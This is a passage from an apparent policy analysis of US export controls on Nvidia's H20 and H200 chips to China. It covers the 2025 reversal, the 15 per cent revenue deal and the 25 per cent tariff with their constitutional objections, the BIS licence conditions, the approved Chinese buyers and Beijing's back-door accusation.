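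Even if officials traded the restriction away in July, there is little evidence that they imposed it in April for that purpose. They had worked on it for months, starting before China's rare earth controls of 4 April. They told Nvidia that it would last indefinitely, and Kessler denied under oath that BIS imposed controls to gain leverage. According to Rhodium Group, officials did not claim until July that the ban had been meant for bargaining from the start.

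A later trade is more plausible, but it is unclear what the United States would have received for the H20. It had already agreed to drop its licence requirement for chip-design software in return for rare earth magnets. Perhaps China was holding back magnets until it got the H20 too, or perhaps Washington allowed the sales to keep the talks friendly. No official named anything China did specifically in return for the H20.

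#### A concession to Nvidia

The assurance came four days after Huang met Trump. The House Democrats' letter cites a New York Times report that Trump made the decision by the end of that hour-long meeting. If so, the trade explanation may have come afterwards. That would also explain why Hassett and Bessent spoke in June as if they knew nothing of it.

Lobbying had not been enough in April. Nvidia reportedly promised investments after the Mar-a-Lago dinner, and on 14 April it announced plans to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States, but the government still restricted the H20 and kept the restriction in place. Huang played down his part in the reversal, according to Newsday (2025), although a chief executive would be unlikely to boast of having changed the president's mind. The difference by July was probably that China had shown how much damage it could do by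 restricting magnet exports, and that Huang had found more officials who agreed with him.

#### A policy of keeping China dependent

Huang had argued since at least May that China would build AI with or without American chips, and that a ban would only strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Lutnick made much the same case in July. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", and Newsio (2025) quotes him saying that the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build". Bessent said that Huawei and others already had a chip equivalent to the H20, so a ban would only cost Nvidia sales. He worried about a "digital Belt and Road", in which Chinese-built AI infrastructure would spread through other countries. Fortune (2025) reports that he was still making this argument in August.

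Rhodium Group called this a "sliding scale", under which the United States sells better chips as China's own improve. The Biden administration had instead set a fixed limit on performance and tried to widen the American lead. The December decision to allow the H200, a far stronger chip, is further evidence that officials had changed their policy rather than made a single trade.

But this argument makes the timing hard to explain. The House Democrats pointed out that if Huawei already had an equivalent chip in July, it was unclear why the government had called the H20 a threat in April. A comparable Chinese chip also does little to replace the H20 if Huawei can't make enough. Rhodium Group reported that internal US government estimates put Huawei's 2025 production of its Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more. Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million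 of its newer Blackwell chips that year.

The policy could also be self-defeating because, as Rhodium Group observed, relaxing US limits whenever Chinese chips improve gives China another reason to invest in its own chips. China later discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and by May 2026 Nvidia's forecast included no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. These developments are evidence that the policy was unlikely to succeed, but officials could still have believed in it in July 2025.

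Most likely, Nvidia persuaded the administration to change its policy, and officials then presented the change as a concession in the trade talks. This explanation fits the June denials, the timing of Huang's meeting and the arguments officials were still using in August. It doesn't rule out a private promise to China of the kind Lutnick described.

Lutnick and Bessent argued that selling the chips to China serves American interests. If so, any condition that puts off buyers also harms those interests, which leaves Washington in a poor position to demand much in return for the sales.

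### What the United States did not ask for

In July officials spoke about magnets, market share and competition with Huawei. Neither they nor Nvidia, in its announcement, mentioned any condition on how Chinese companies would use the H20 or make their models safe. Officials also did not explain how they would keep the chips out of the supercomputers that had worried them in April. The closest thing to a safeguard reported at the time was a list of approved Chinese customers, on which companies had to register before they could buy. One of Reuters' sources said that Nvidia had put the list together. BIS does not normally publish licences, so these may have contained private terms, but no official claimed that they dealt with AI safety.

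The chip was valuable enough that a request might have succeeded. Reuters' sources said Chinese companies were scrambling to order it. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that a million H20s could greatly narrow the American lead in AI or even end it. In a separate letter on 22 July, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP said the restriction had directly hindered DeepSeek's efforts to train a successor to R1, its reasoning model.

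Because the H20 is best at running models, a safety condition on its release could have focused on companies that offer models to the public. For example, the United States could have asked Chinese cloud providers to test models before running them on H20s and to report serious incidents. There is no public sign that American officials sought such a condition. China might have refused it, and compliance would have been hard to check.

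Nvidia said in its July announcement that Huang's meetings in Beijing had touched on how researchers could advance "safe and secure AI". This was the company's own account and committed nobody to anything. In August the US government did add a term to the H20 licences, which gave it 15 per cent of the sales.

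## The government's share of chip sales

In return for the H20 licences of August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling the chip in China. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. For the H200, the government instead imposed a 25 per cent import tariff in January 2026. Lawyers have objected to both charges, partly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

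### How Trump and Huang settled on 15 per cent

The US government granted the licences two days after Huang met Trump again, and approved AMD's exports at the same time, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the market research firm TrendForce (2025). Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported the terms on 10 August, citing one person familiar with the matter. Trump confirmed them the next day and called the H20 "obsolete". He said he had first wanted 20 per cent and Huang had negotiated him down to 15 (Fortune, 2025).

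Trump described the money as his condition for allowing the sales, saying he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something" (quoted in Dong 2026, *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*). This makes it hard to argue that the payment was voluntary and unconnected to the licences. Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies hoping to sell sensitive technology to China.

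### Whether Nvidia paid anything

Nvidia described the deal to investors much more cautiously than Trump had to reporters. On 27 August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 per cent but had not published a regulation requiring it. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia warned in a later filing that a request for part of its revenue could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement.

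Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that Nvidia would have owed the government $1.1 billion of that under the new deal.

There was little revenue to share, mainly because China restricted purchases of the chips. In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia put its H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, so the government's 15 per cent share would be about $9 million. It is unclear whether Nvidia paid even this amount, or whether AMD paid anything.

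### The constitutional ban on taxing exports

The Export Clause of the Constitution reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress cannot waive it by passing a law. Erik Jensen, a law professor who has studied the clause's history, told Fortune (2025) that he knew of no precedent for the deal with Nvidia and AMD.

The Supreme Court interpreted the clause strictly in two cases in the 1990s. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the company challenged a federal insurance tax as applied to policies covering goods in transit abroad. The tax was not aimed at exporters and applied to the insurance, not the goods. The Court still ruled for IBM because insuring a shipment is so closely tied to exporting it that a tax on the policy is effectively a tax on the export.

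*United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) concerned a charge on cargo leaving American ports. The government defended it as a user fee, a payment for a service it provides. The Supreme Court struck it down for exports because it "bears the indicia of a tax", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* Exporters paid according to the value of their cargo, which is a poor measure of how much they use a port. The owner of a container of jewellery would have paid far more than the owner of a container of gravel, even though both containers take up the same space on the dock.

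The 15 per cent share has the same weakness. Nvidia would owe $15 million on sales of $100 million and $150 million on sales of $1 billion, although BIS might do no more work on the larger licence. The government also couldn't easily compare the payment to an ordinary corporate tax. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has allowed a tax on the entire net income of a company that mostly exports. But the 15 per cent applied only to sales to China.

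The best defence of the August deal is that the chips may not count as "exported from any State", because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and many go to customers without entering the United States. *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises this argument, and Dong accepts that some cases support it, although the Supreme Court has not settled the question. CSIS also considers the defence that the charge is based on revenue rather than the number of chips exported, but expects courts to reject it.

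### The ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, separately provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. This ban applies wherever the goods are shipped from, so the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that the payments had no basis in statute even if the chips went straight from Taiwan to China.

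The government could argue that the companies made a separate agreement with the White House and that BIS charged nothing. Several former export control officials doubted this would work. One of them, Kendler, now a lawyer at Mayer Brown, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process". Trump's account makes the argument harder to defend because he directly linked the payment to permission to sell.

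Dong also objects that the 15 per cent is a tax Congress never approved. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Agencies can charge for specific services if Congress lets them, but the Supreme Court has distinguished such charges from payments that raise general revenue. The 15 per cent was unrelated to BIS's cost of reviewing an application.

Congress could remove two of these obstacles by repealing the fee ban and authorising the charge. It could not remove the Export Clause.

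### How the administration replied

The administration mostly defended the August deal as good policy and said less about the law. Bessent argued that the chips in the deal raised no national security concerns, according to Fortune (2025). His argument addresses the objection to selling dangerous technology for money, but the Export Clause bars taxes on exports of harmless goods too.

Bessent's argument also undermines the reason for charging Nvidia. If the supercomputer risk that BIS had cited in April no longer mattered, the government could have dropped the licence requirement and let Nvidia sell the H20 without paying.

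Some observers thought the deal might survive anyway. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) quoted a former export control official who said the deal smacked of "bribery or blackmail, or both", but suggested it might technically be legal.

### How the H200 tariff works

When Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, he promised the government 25 per cent but did not say of what. The next month his administration turned the promise into an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security.

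An import tariff is an odd way to charge for chips made in Taiwan and sold in China. It works because of a separate BIS rule that sends the chips through the United States:

1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia then has to bring it to the United States, because BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test each shipment before it can go to China.
2. Nvidia pays a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the country.
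3. The laboratory confirms that the chips are within the permitted technical limits, and Nvidia can then send them to a licensed Chinese buyer.

Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), does not mention China. Its tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, startups, public bodies and most other domestic uses, which leaves chips going abroad. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, likewise describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

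The proclamation also rules out "drawback", a refund of import duties that companies can often claim when they re-export the goods. Otherwise, Nvidia might recover the tariff as soon as the chips left for China.

Nvidia confirmed in a 2026 filing that the inspection requirement makes the H200 subject to the tariff. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that triggering the tariff is widely accepted to be the inspection's purpose. The tests could still have some security value, since they check that Nvidia is not sending a more powerful chip than its licence allows, but a laboratory in Taiwan could presumably perform the same tests.

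### What each charge would raise

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter ended 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The table applies both rates to that figure.

| | August 2025 arrangement | January 2026 tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | H20 and MI308 | H200 and similar chips |
| Rate | 15 per cent of sales revenue | 25 per cent of customs value |
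| Legal form | No published regulation | Import tariff under Section 232 |
| Charge on $2.4 billion | $360 million | $600 million, if customs value equals sales |

The $600 million is only an illustration. A tariff applies to the value of the goods when they enter the country, which can be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. If the customs value of these chips was $1.8 billion, for example, the tariff would be $450 million, or 18.75 per cent of sales. Nvidia may also have imported some of the chips in an earlier quarter than it sold them.

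The tariff also lowers Nvidia's taxable profit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, a $600 million tariff could reduce the company's income tax by up to $126 million. The government's net gain from the tariff would then be about $474 million.

Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecast. Until they resume, the tariff will raise nothing from Nvidia's sales to China.

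### Whether the tariff answers the objections

The tariff has a clearer legal basis than the August deal because Congress authorised the president to impose duties under Section 232. The Supreme Court noted this in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, its February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs.

Section 232 may not cover this tariff, though. The Commerce Department found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs and depends too heavily on imports. A tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China does little to reduce that dependence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law allows. The timing supports this reading, since Trump announced the 25 per cent on 8 December, before the Commerce Department sent him its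 findings on 22 December.

Companies have little reason to build an American production line for the H200, because the chip is a generation old and its Chinese sales depend on licences that the government can withdraw. This weakens the argument supporters could make that the tariff encourages domestic production because companies can, in principle, avoid it by making the chips in the United States.

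The new design helps the government under the Export Clause because it now collects the money on import, and an H200 made in the United States could go to China without any tariff. But the chips now leave from American soil, so the government can no longer argue that they are not exported from a state. Dong contends that courts should look at what a charge does in practice. She cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on marine insurance for exports because it fell on the process of exporting.

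It is harder to predict how a court would apply the fee ban, because none appears to have interpreted it. The government can argue that the ban does not cover the tariff, which comes from a different law and is not mentioned in BIS's rule on the H200. But the ban's words "in connection with" seem broad enough to cover a charge under another law. The tariff and the BIS rule also took effect on the same day, and Nvidia cannot use its H200 licences without paying the tariff. On balance, the tariff provides the legal authority for a charge that was previously missing, but the other objections largely remain.

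### Why a court may never decide

Nvidia and AMD have the most obvious grounds for a lawsuit but little reason to bring one. If they won, they would no longer owe the charge, but the government could refuse the licences and they would lose the sales. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, arguing that the law forbids such payments, but they asked only for access to its records.

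Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group and wants someone to sue, argues that many others could. Her reasoning is that the government would not have granted the licences without the payments, so anyone whom the licences harm can challenge the payments. That could include:

- Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which now face more competition from Nvidia
- cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, who may buy chips instead
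- American AI developers whose Chinese rivals gain compute
- American buyers who face higher prices or longer waits for chips
- states that collect less corporate tax because the charge reduces Nvidia's profits

The Congressional Research Service is less confident about who could sue. A plaintiff would also have to get past a provision that shields most BIS decisions from ordinary court review. Courts can make an exception when an agency violates a specific prohibition, and Dong thinks the fee ban is clear enough to qualify. Because of these hurdles, both charges could operate for years even if they are illegal.

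### Putting a price on a security risk

US officials are supposed to decide whether an AI chip can be exported by judging who will use it and what harm could follow. They can allow the sale, refuse it or impose conditions that reduce the risk. A payment to the US Treasury does not reduce the risk, because the same buyer gets the same chip. TechRadar's *15% of Nvidia and AMD China chip sales* noted that the government had added no measures to address the security threat when it took its 15 per cent share.

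Critics see the deal as selling an exemption from a security rule. They argue that if the H20 was too dangerous to export in April 2025, giving the government 15 per cent of the proceeds did not make it safe. Fortune wrote that the deal turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip". The payments also give the government a financial interest in approving sales, so allies whom Washington asks to restrict their own exports may wonder whether its reasons are commercial.

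The Tax Policy Center, a research group, also raised practical objections. It expected the charge to encourage smuggling and sales through middlemen in other countries, and to give China another reason to make its own chips.

The administration presented the government as a business partner that shares in the companies' success. The case for taking a share is reasonable if officials have already decided, on security grounds alone, that a chip is safe to sell. A licence for a market that few competitors can enter is valuable, and taxpayers might as well receive some of that value. Kress argued more broadly that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy.

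A charge could improve security if it discouraged the riskiest sales, as a pollution tax discourages pollution. The government charges more for the stronger chip, but Trump's account of starting at 20 per cent and settling for 15 suggests that nobody based the rate on an estimate of risk. The charge also does little to discourage Chinese buyers if Nvidia does not add it to the price.

The critics have the stronger case, because Trump made the payment a condition of the permission instead of first deciding whether the sales were safe. The money is also a small sum for the government, which spends about $7 trillion a year. At that rate, $600 million would last about 45 minutes.

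### Who bears the cost

The seller owes the money in both arrangements. Nvidia said in its filing for the quarter to July 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the H200 tariff on to customers and did not expect to. Chinese buyers therefore paid none of it, and the Chinese government did not have to change any policy to get the chips.

The deals show that Washington could attach a new and expensive term to a chip licence within days and that Nvidia would accept it. Most of the legal objections arise because the term involved money. The bans on export taxes and licence fees would not prevent BIS from setting a safety condition, such as model testing. The difficulty would be getting the buyer and the Chinese government to agree, which the United States did not need to do to collect money from Nvidia.

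## The H200: approved in December 2025, with conditions

The 25 per cent charge was only one of the terms on the H200. In January 2026 BIS published a rule with nine conditions for selling the chip to China, covering how many chips Nvidia may sell, who may use them and how an American laboratory must test them. Trump had approved the sales five weeks earlier, apparently before his officials had settled the conditions. The conditions bind Nvidia and its customers, and the Chinese government did not have to agree to any of them.

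### How Trump settled on the H200

For much of autumn 2025, the question was whether China could have a chip from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. In August, when he confirmed the 15 per cent deal at a news conference, Trump said he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent. On his way to Busan in late October, he said he expected to discuss Blackwell with Xi. After the meeting he told reporters they had discussed chips but not Blackwell, and a few days later he said in a television interview that only the United States would have the most advanced chips.

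Officials spent the following weeks considering the H200, which belongs to the older Hopper generation. Lutnick said in late November that Trump would decide himself. Huang met Trump on 3 December. On 8 December Trump announced on social media that he had told Xi the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that Xi had "responded positively". Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, were not part of the deal.

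The H200 was less than Nvidia might have hoped for in August, but its total processing performance of 15,832 is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the main export threshold. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) estimated that it was about 30 per cent more powerful than the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027.

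### What the United States received

Trump approved the H200 six weeks after the Busan truce and seemed to get no concession from China in return, only a positive response from Xi. Phillips-Robins, then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Trump had won the truce without offering chips. The only payment Trump mentioned for the H200 was the 25 per cent, which comes from Nvidia.

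Phillips-Robins thought Washington could still get concessions from China later. Because each licence covers a set number of chips, the Commerce Department could release the chips in small batches and hold back each batch until China made progress on, say, rare earth shipments.

In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates deals for millions of Nvidia processors, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000 chips. Lutnick had reportedly held them up until Emirati leaders followed through on promised investments in the United States. In this case, American officials made chip licences depend on a foreign government's actions, and they could use the same method to ask for safety measures.

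The United States does not seem to have used the licences to win concessions from China. By 11 May 2026, around the time of the Beijing summit, BIS had approved licences for hundreds of thousands of chips, and the published results of the summit include no Chinese concession in return.

### The administration's reasons

The administration argued that the sales were good for the United States in themselves. Trump said they would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The manufacturing claim is weak because TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

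Sacks argued that selling American chips would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

White House officials also seem to have believed that Huawei had already nearly caught up. In a letter to Lutnick on 12 December, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a news report that officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with NVL72, an Nvidia system built from Blackwell chips, and found that they performed equally well. The committee disputed the reasoning. Huawei's system uses 384 processors and Nvidia's uses 72, so Huawei needs more than five chips to match one of Nvidia's. This approach requires making a great many chips, and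 Phillips-Robins cites estimates that American companies would produce at least fifty times as much chip performance as Chinese ones in 2026.

This argument is also in tension with the conditions that followed. To take customers from Huawei, Nvidia should sell as many chips as China will buy, but to preserve an American lead in compute, it should sell few. Phillips-Robins quotes an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if sales were unrestricted. The American advantage in installed AI compute would then fall from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times.

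In his announcement, Trump promised sales "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security". A month later it was still unclear what that meant, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). BIS published the conditions the following week.

### Which chips and buyers qualify

The rule moves some applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Unlike the main export threshold, these limits include memory bandwidth. The table compares the limits with the manufacturers' figures for several chips.

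| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| **Limit in the rule** | **21,000** | **6,500** |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

BIS evidently set the TPP limit to fit AMD's chip, which is just below it. The B200 exceeds both limits by a wide margin.

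The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still presume denial if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, or if Nvidia wants to ship them to China directly from Taiwan.

Meeting all the conditions does not guarantee a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to check the certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", which leaves open how thorough the checks will be. Much of what Nvidia has to certify is information that only its Chinese customer has.

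### The cap on volume and the supply test

Under the regulation, the exporter must show for each model that the combined TPP of the chips going to China and Macau will be no more than half the combined TPP of those it shipped for use in the United States between the model's launch and the date of the application. BusinessWorld summarised this cap less precisely, as 50 per cent of the chips sold to American customers.

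If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s for use in the United States since 2024, it can send up to 500,000 to China. Shipping another 100,000 to American users would raise the Chinese allowance by 50,000. A chip designed only for China would have an allowance of zero, so Nvidia cannot design a special model to fit the limits, as it did with the H20.

The cap limits exports to China as a share of American sales, and BIS checks compliance using sales figures that the exporter supplies. Those figures could mislead if chips that Nvidia counted as American sales later went abroad. A more basic weakness is that the cap isn't tied to how much compute would be dangerous for China to have. It rises with past American sales of an ageing chip, and each eligible model has its own allowance. The cap can still limit exports, though. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025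 and May 2026. To fit them all under the cap, Nvidia and AMD would have needed to ship 6.8 million of the same models to American users.

The exporter must also show that the sales will not harm American supply. It certifies that they will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, and that they will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does.)

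This is hard to verify because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on closely related production lines, so the capacity used to make an H200 for China could nearly always have made a chip for an American buyer. Nvidia can reply that it had spare capacity or old stock, and BIS would need to understand both companies' production plans to check this. The wording on capacity covers foundries but not memory factories, so a memory shortage counts only if it delays an American order.

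### The laboratory test

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are what the exporter said they were. It checks four properties:

- total processing performance
- memory bandwidth
- the speed of the chip's connections to other chips
- the amount of memory packaged with the processor

Each must be at or below the figure in the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the exporter or the buyer, or benefit from the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason.

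This is the best-verified condition in the rule because a laboratory outside the transaction tests the chips themselves. But the laboratory may test only a sample it chooses from each batch, so it could miss a few chips that differ from the rest, and it depends on fees from the business it inspects. BIS's press release described the test as verifying the product's "performance and security", but the regulation lists only performance measurements and does not require the laboratory to look for a way to track or disable the chip.

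Nvidia has little motive to ship a more powerful chip under an H200 licence, because doing so would risk all its licensed business in China. The greater risks come after delivery, when the laboratory has finished its work.

### Checks on users

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No company on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.

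Nvidia makes this confirmation, and BIS and the other departments review it. This check could fail because a civilian company can do military work on the same computers that run its shopping site, and because a buyer can pass the chips on to others. Phillips-Robins expected the US government to struggle to prevent resale inside China. American officials can visit a Chinese data centre only if China's Commerce Ministry cooperates.

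The bar is also narrow in that being on the Defense Department's separate list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military does not by itself block a licence. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are on the 2026 list, and BIS approved chips for all four. The Defense Department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

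The buyer must have "know your customer" procedures, or checks on its own customers, and must describe them to Nvidia, which passes the description to BIS. Nvidia must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site. These descriptions offer little assurance if the buyer is a front company. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* recounts how the New York Times looked for two companies approved to buy H200s in November 2026 and found empty offices. Receptionists in the buildings did not recognise the companies' names. The companies' executives had links to other firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military.

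Many users of AI chips rent time on them from a cloud provider rather than owning them. BIS therefore wants a list of the intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The buyer provides the list through Nvidia. A large cloud provider gains and loses customers every day, so the list would quickly go out of date. A barred user could also rent through an intermediary that looks harmless.

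Cloud providers and their customers also may not give barred users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips, which would include a chatbot. The limit on passing model weights to undisclosed users applies to cloud providers too.

The restriction on weights could have a large effect if BIS enforced it literally. Alibaba runs a cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models. If it trained one of them on licensed H200s, publishing the weights would seem to be a transfer to undisclosed users. But BIS would have to prove which chips Alibaba had used, which is difficult when a company owns several kinds. The restriction does not cover a developer that buys chips only for its own use.

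### Commercial, security and safety terms

BIS presents all its conditions as protecting national security, but some mainly protect American customers, so the table classifies each condition by what it does.

| Condition | Type | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth | Security | The American lead in the newest chips |
| Sales figures and specifications from the exporter | Commercial and security | Supplies the data for the cap and the laboratory test |
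| No delay or lost capacity for American buyers | Commercial | American customers' access to chips |
| Cap of half of American shipments | Commercial and security | The American lead in total compute |
| No military or weapons use | Security | Keeps chips from armed forces and weapons programmes |
| Customer checks by the buyer | Security | Keeps out barred users |
| List of remote users | Security | Keeps out barred users who rent |
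| Limits on passing on weights and algorithms | Security | Keeps trained models from barred or undisclosed users |
| Physical security at the buyer's site | Security | The chips themselves |
| Independent laboratory test | Security, and commercial because it triggers the tariff | Confirms the chip's specifications |

None of these is a safety condition. The laboratory takes four measurements of how fast a chip multiplies numbers and moves data, before the buyer has trained anything. No measurement of an H200 could show whether it will help a hospital read X-rays or help train a model capable of breaking into computer networks.

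The rule does not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, before or after release, or to report accidents and misuse. It forbids certain deliberate transfers of weights but sets no standard for protecting weights from thieves, who could copy them over a network. It also does not limit how much compute a buyer may use for a single model.

The amounts involved are large. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s. Nvidia rates the chip at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a buyer linked 75,000 of them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and used 40 per cent of their peak speed, a typical figure for large training runs, the total would be:

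$$75{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations}$$

That is more than twice the 10²⁶-operation threshold above which Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American developers to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 2026 rule would let a Chinese company train a model of that size without testing it.

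Some of the security terms may reduce AI risk as a side effect. The cap slows the growth of Chinese compute, and the restriction on weights could keep a dangerous model from spreading. Neither would make a developer more careful with the models it builds. Individual licences can also contain unpublished terms. Nvidia's spokesperson told CNBC that approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", which is no evidence that those terms cover model safety.

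### Which companies received licences

At first, only the press named the buyers. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that by 14 May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. They included Alibaba, Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The department also approved several distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn.

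By July, more approvals had followed. Shepardson and Freifeld report that one went to a unit of ZTE, the telecoms company that Trump had rescued from a sales ban in 2018. Forkast identifies the unit as ZTE Kangxun and names the other two buyers as Maginfra and a subsidiary of the software company Kingsoft. Maginfra and New Matrix were the two companies with empty offices.

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. They show that BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the figures for four of the buyers:

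- Tencent: 150,000
- Alibaba: 75,000
- Baidu: 43,000
- BYD: 4,000

These four, all on the Defense Department's list, account for 31 per cent of the total. Tencent's figure is twice the reported limit for each customer, perhaps because it includes subsidiaries and possibly AMD chips.

BIS approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had requested, but it is unclear how carefully it reviewed the applications. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion to another user as "low" in every application, according to the committee. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that Nvidia's applications had named Maginfra and New Matrix, which he suspected of being fronts for smuggling.

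Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Kessler sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies. BIS responded to criticism of its approvals by saying that several agencies consult on each decision.

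Phillips-Robins wrote in December that a few hundred thousand chips would leave the American lead largely intact, while several million could overturn it. The number approved through the end of May fell between those two amounts. Far fewer were delivered, and in mid-July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China.

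## Why China held back from buying

Few H200s reached China in the first half of 2026, mainly because the Chinese government did not let companies import them. An American licence allows Nvidia to sell a chip, but a Chinese company also needs its own government's permission to buy it. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and rationed the H200 in 2026, although Chinese developers were short of compute and willing to pay far more than the usual price.

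### The back-door accusation

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the return of the H20, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of "back doors" (hidden ways to bypass a device's security) in the chip and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator was concerned that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025).

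Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cites American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. The statement also cites unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. It mentions no test of an H20.

American politicians had indeed proposed location verification, a technical means of confirming where a chip is after it has been sold. Its supporters want it mainly to catch smugglers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 to require it for export-controlled AI chips, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) cites a similar proposal by Representative Bill Foster as background to the summons. A week before the summons, Trump's AI Action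 Plan recommended that officials explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The word "existing" implied that some chips could already reveal where they were, which can't have reassured Beijing.

The regulator treated tracking and shutdown as parts of the same danger. Confirming a chip's location does not require the ability to shut it down, but a buyer would find it hard to prove that a chip with one feature lacked the other.

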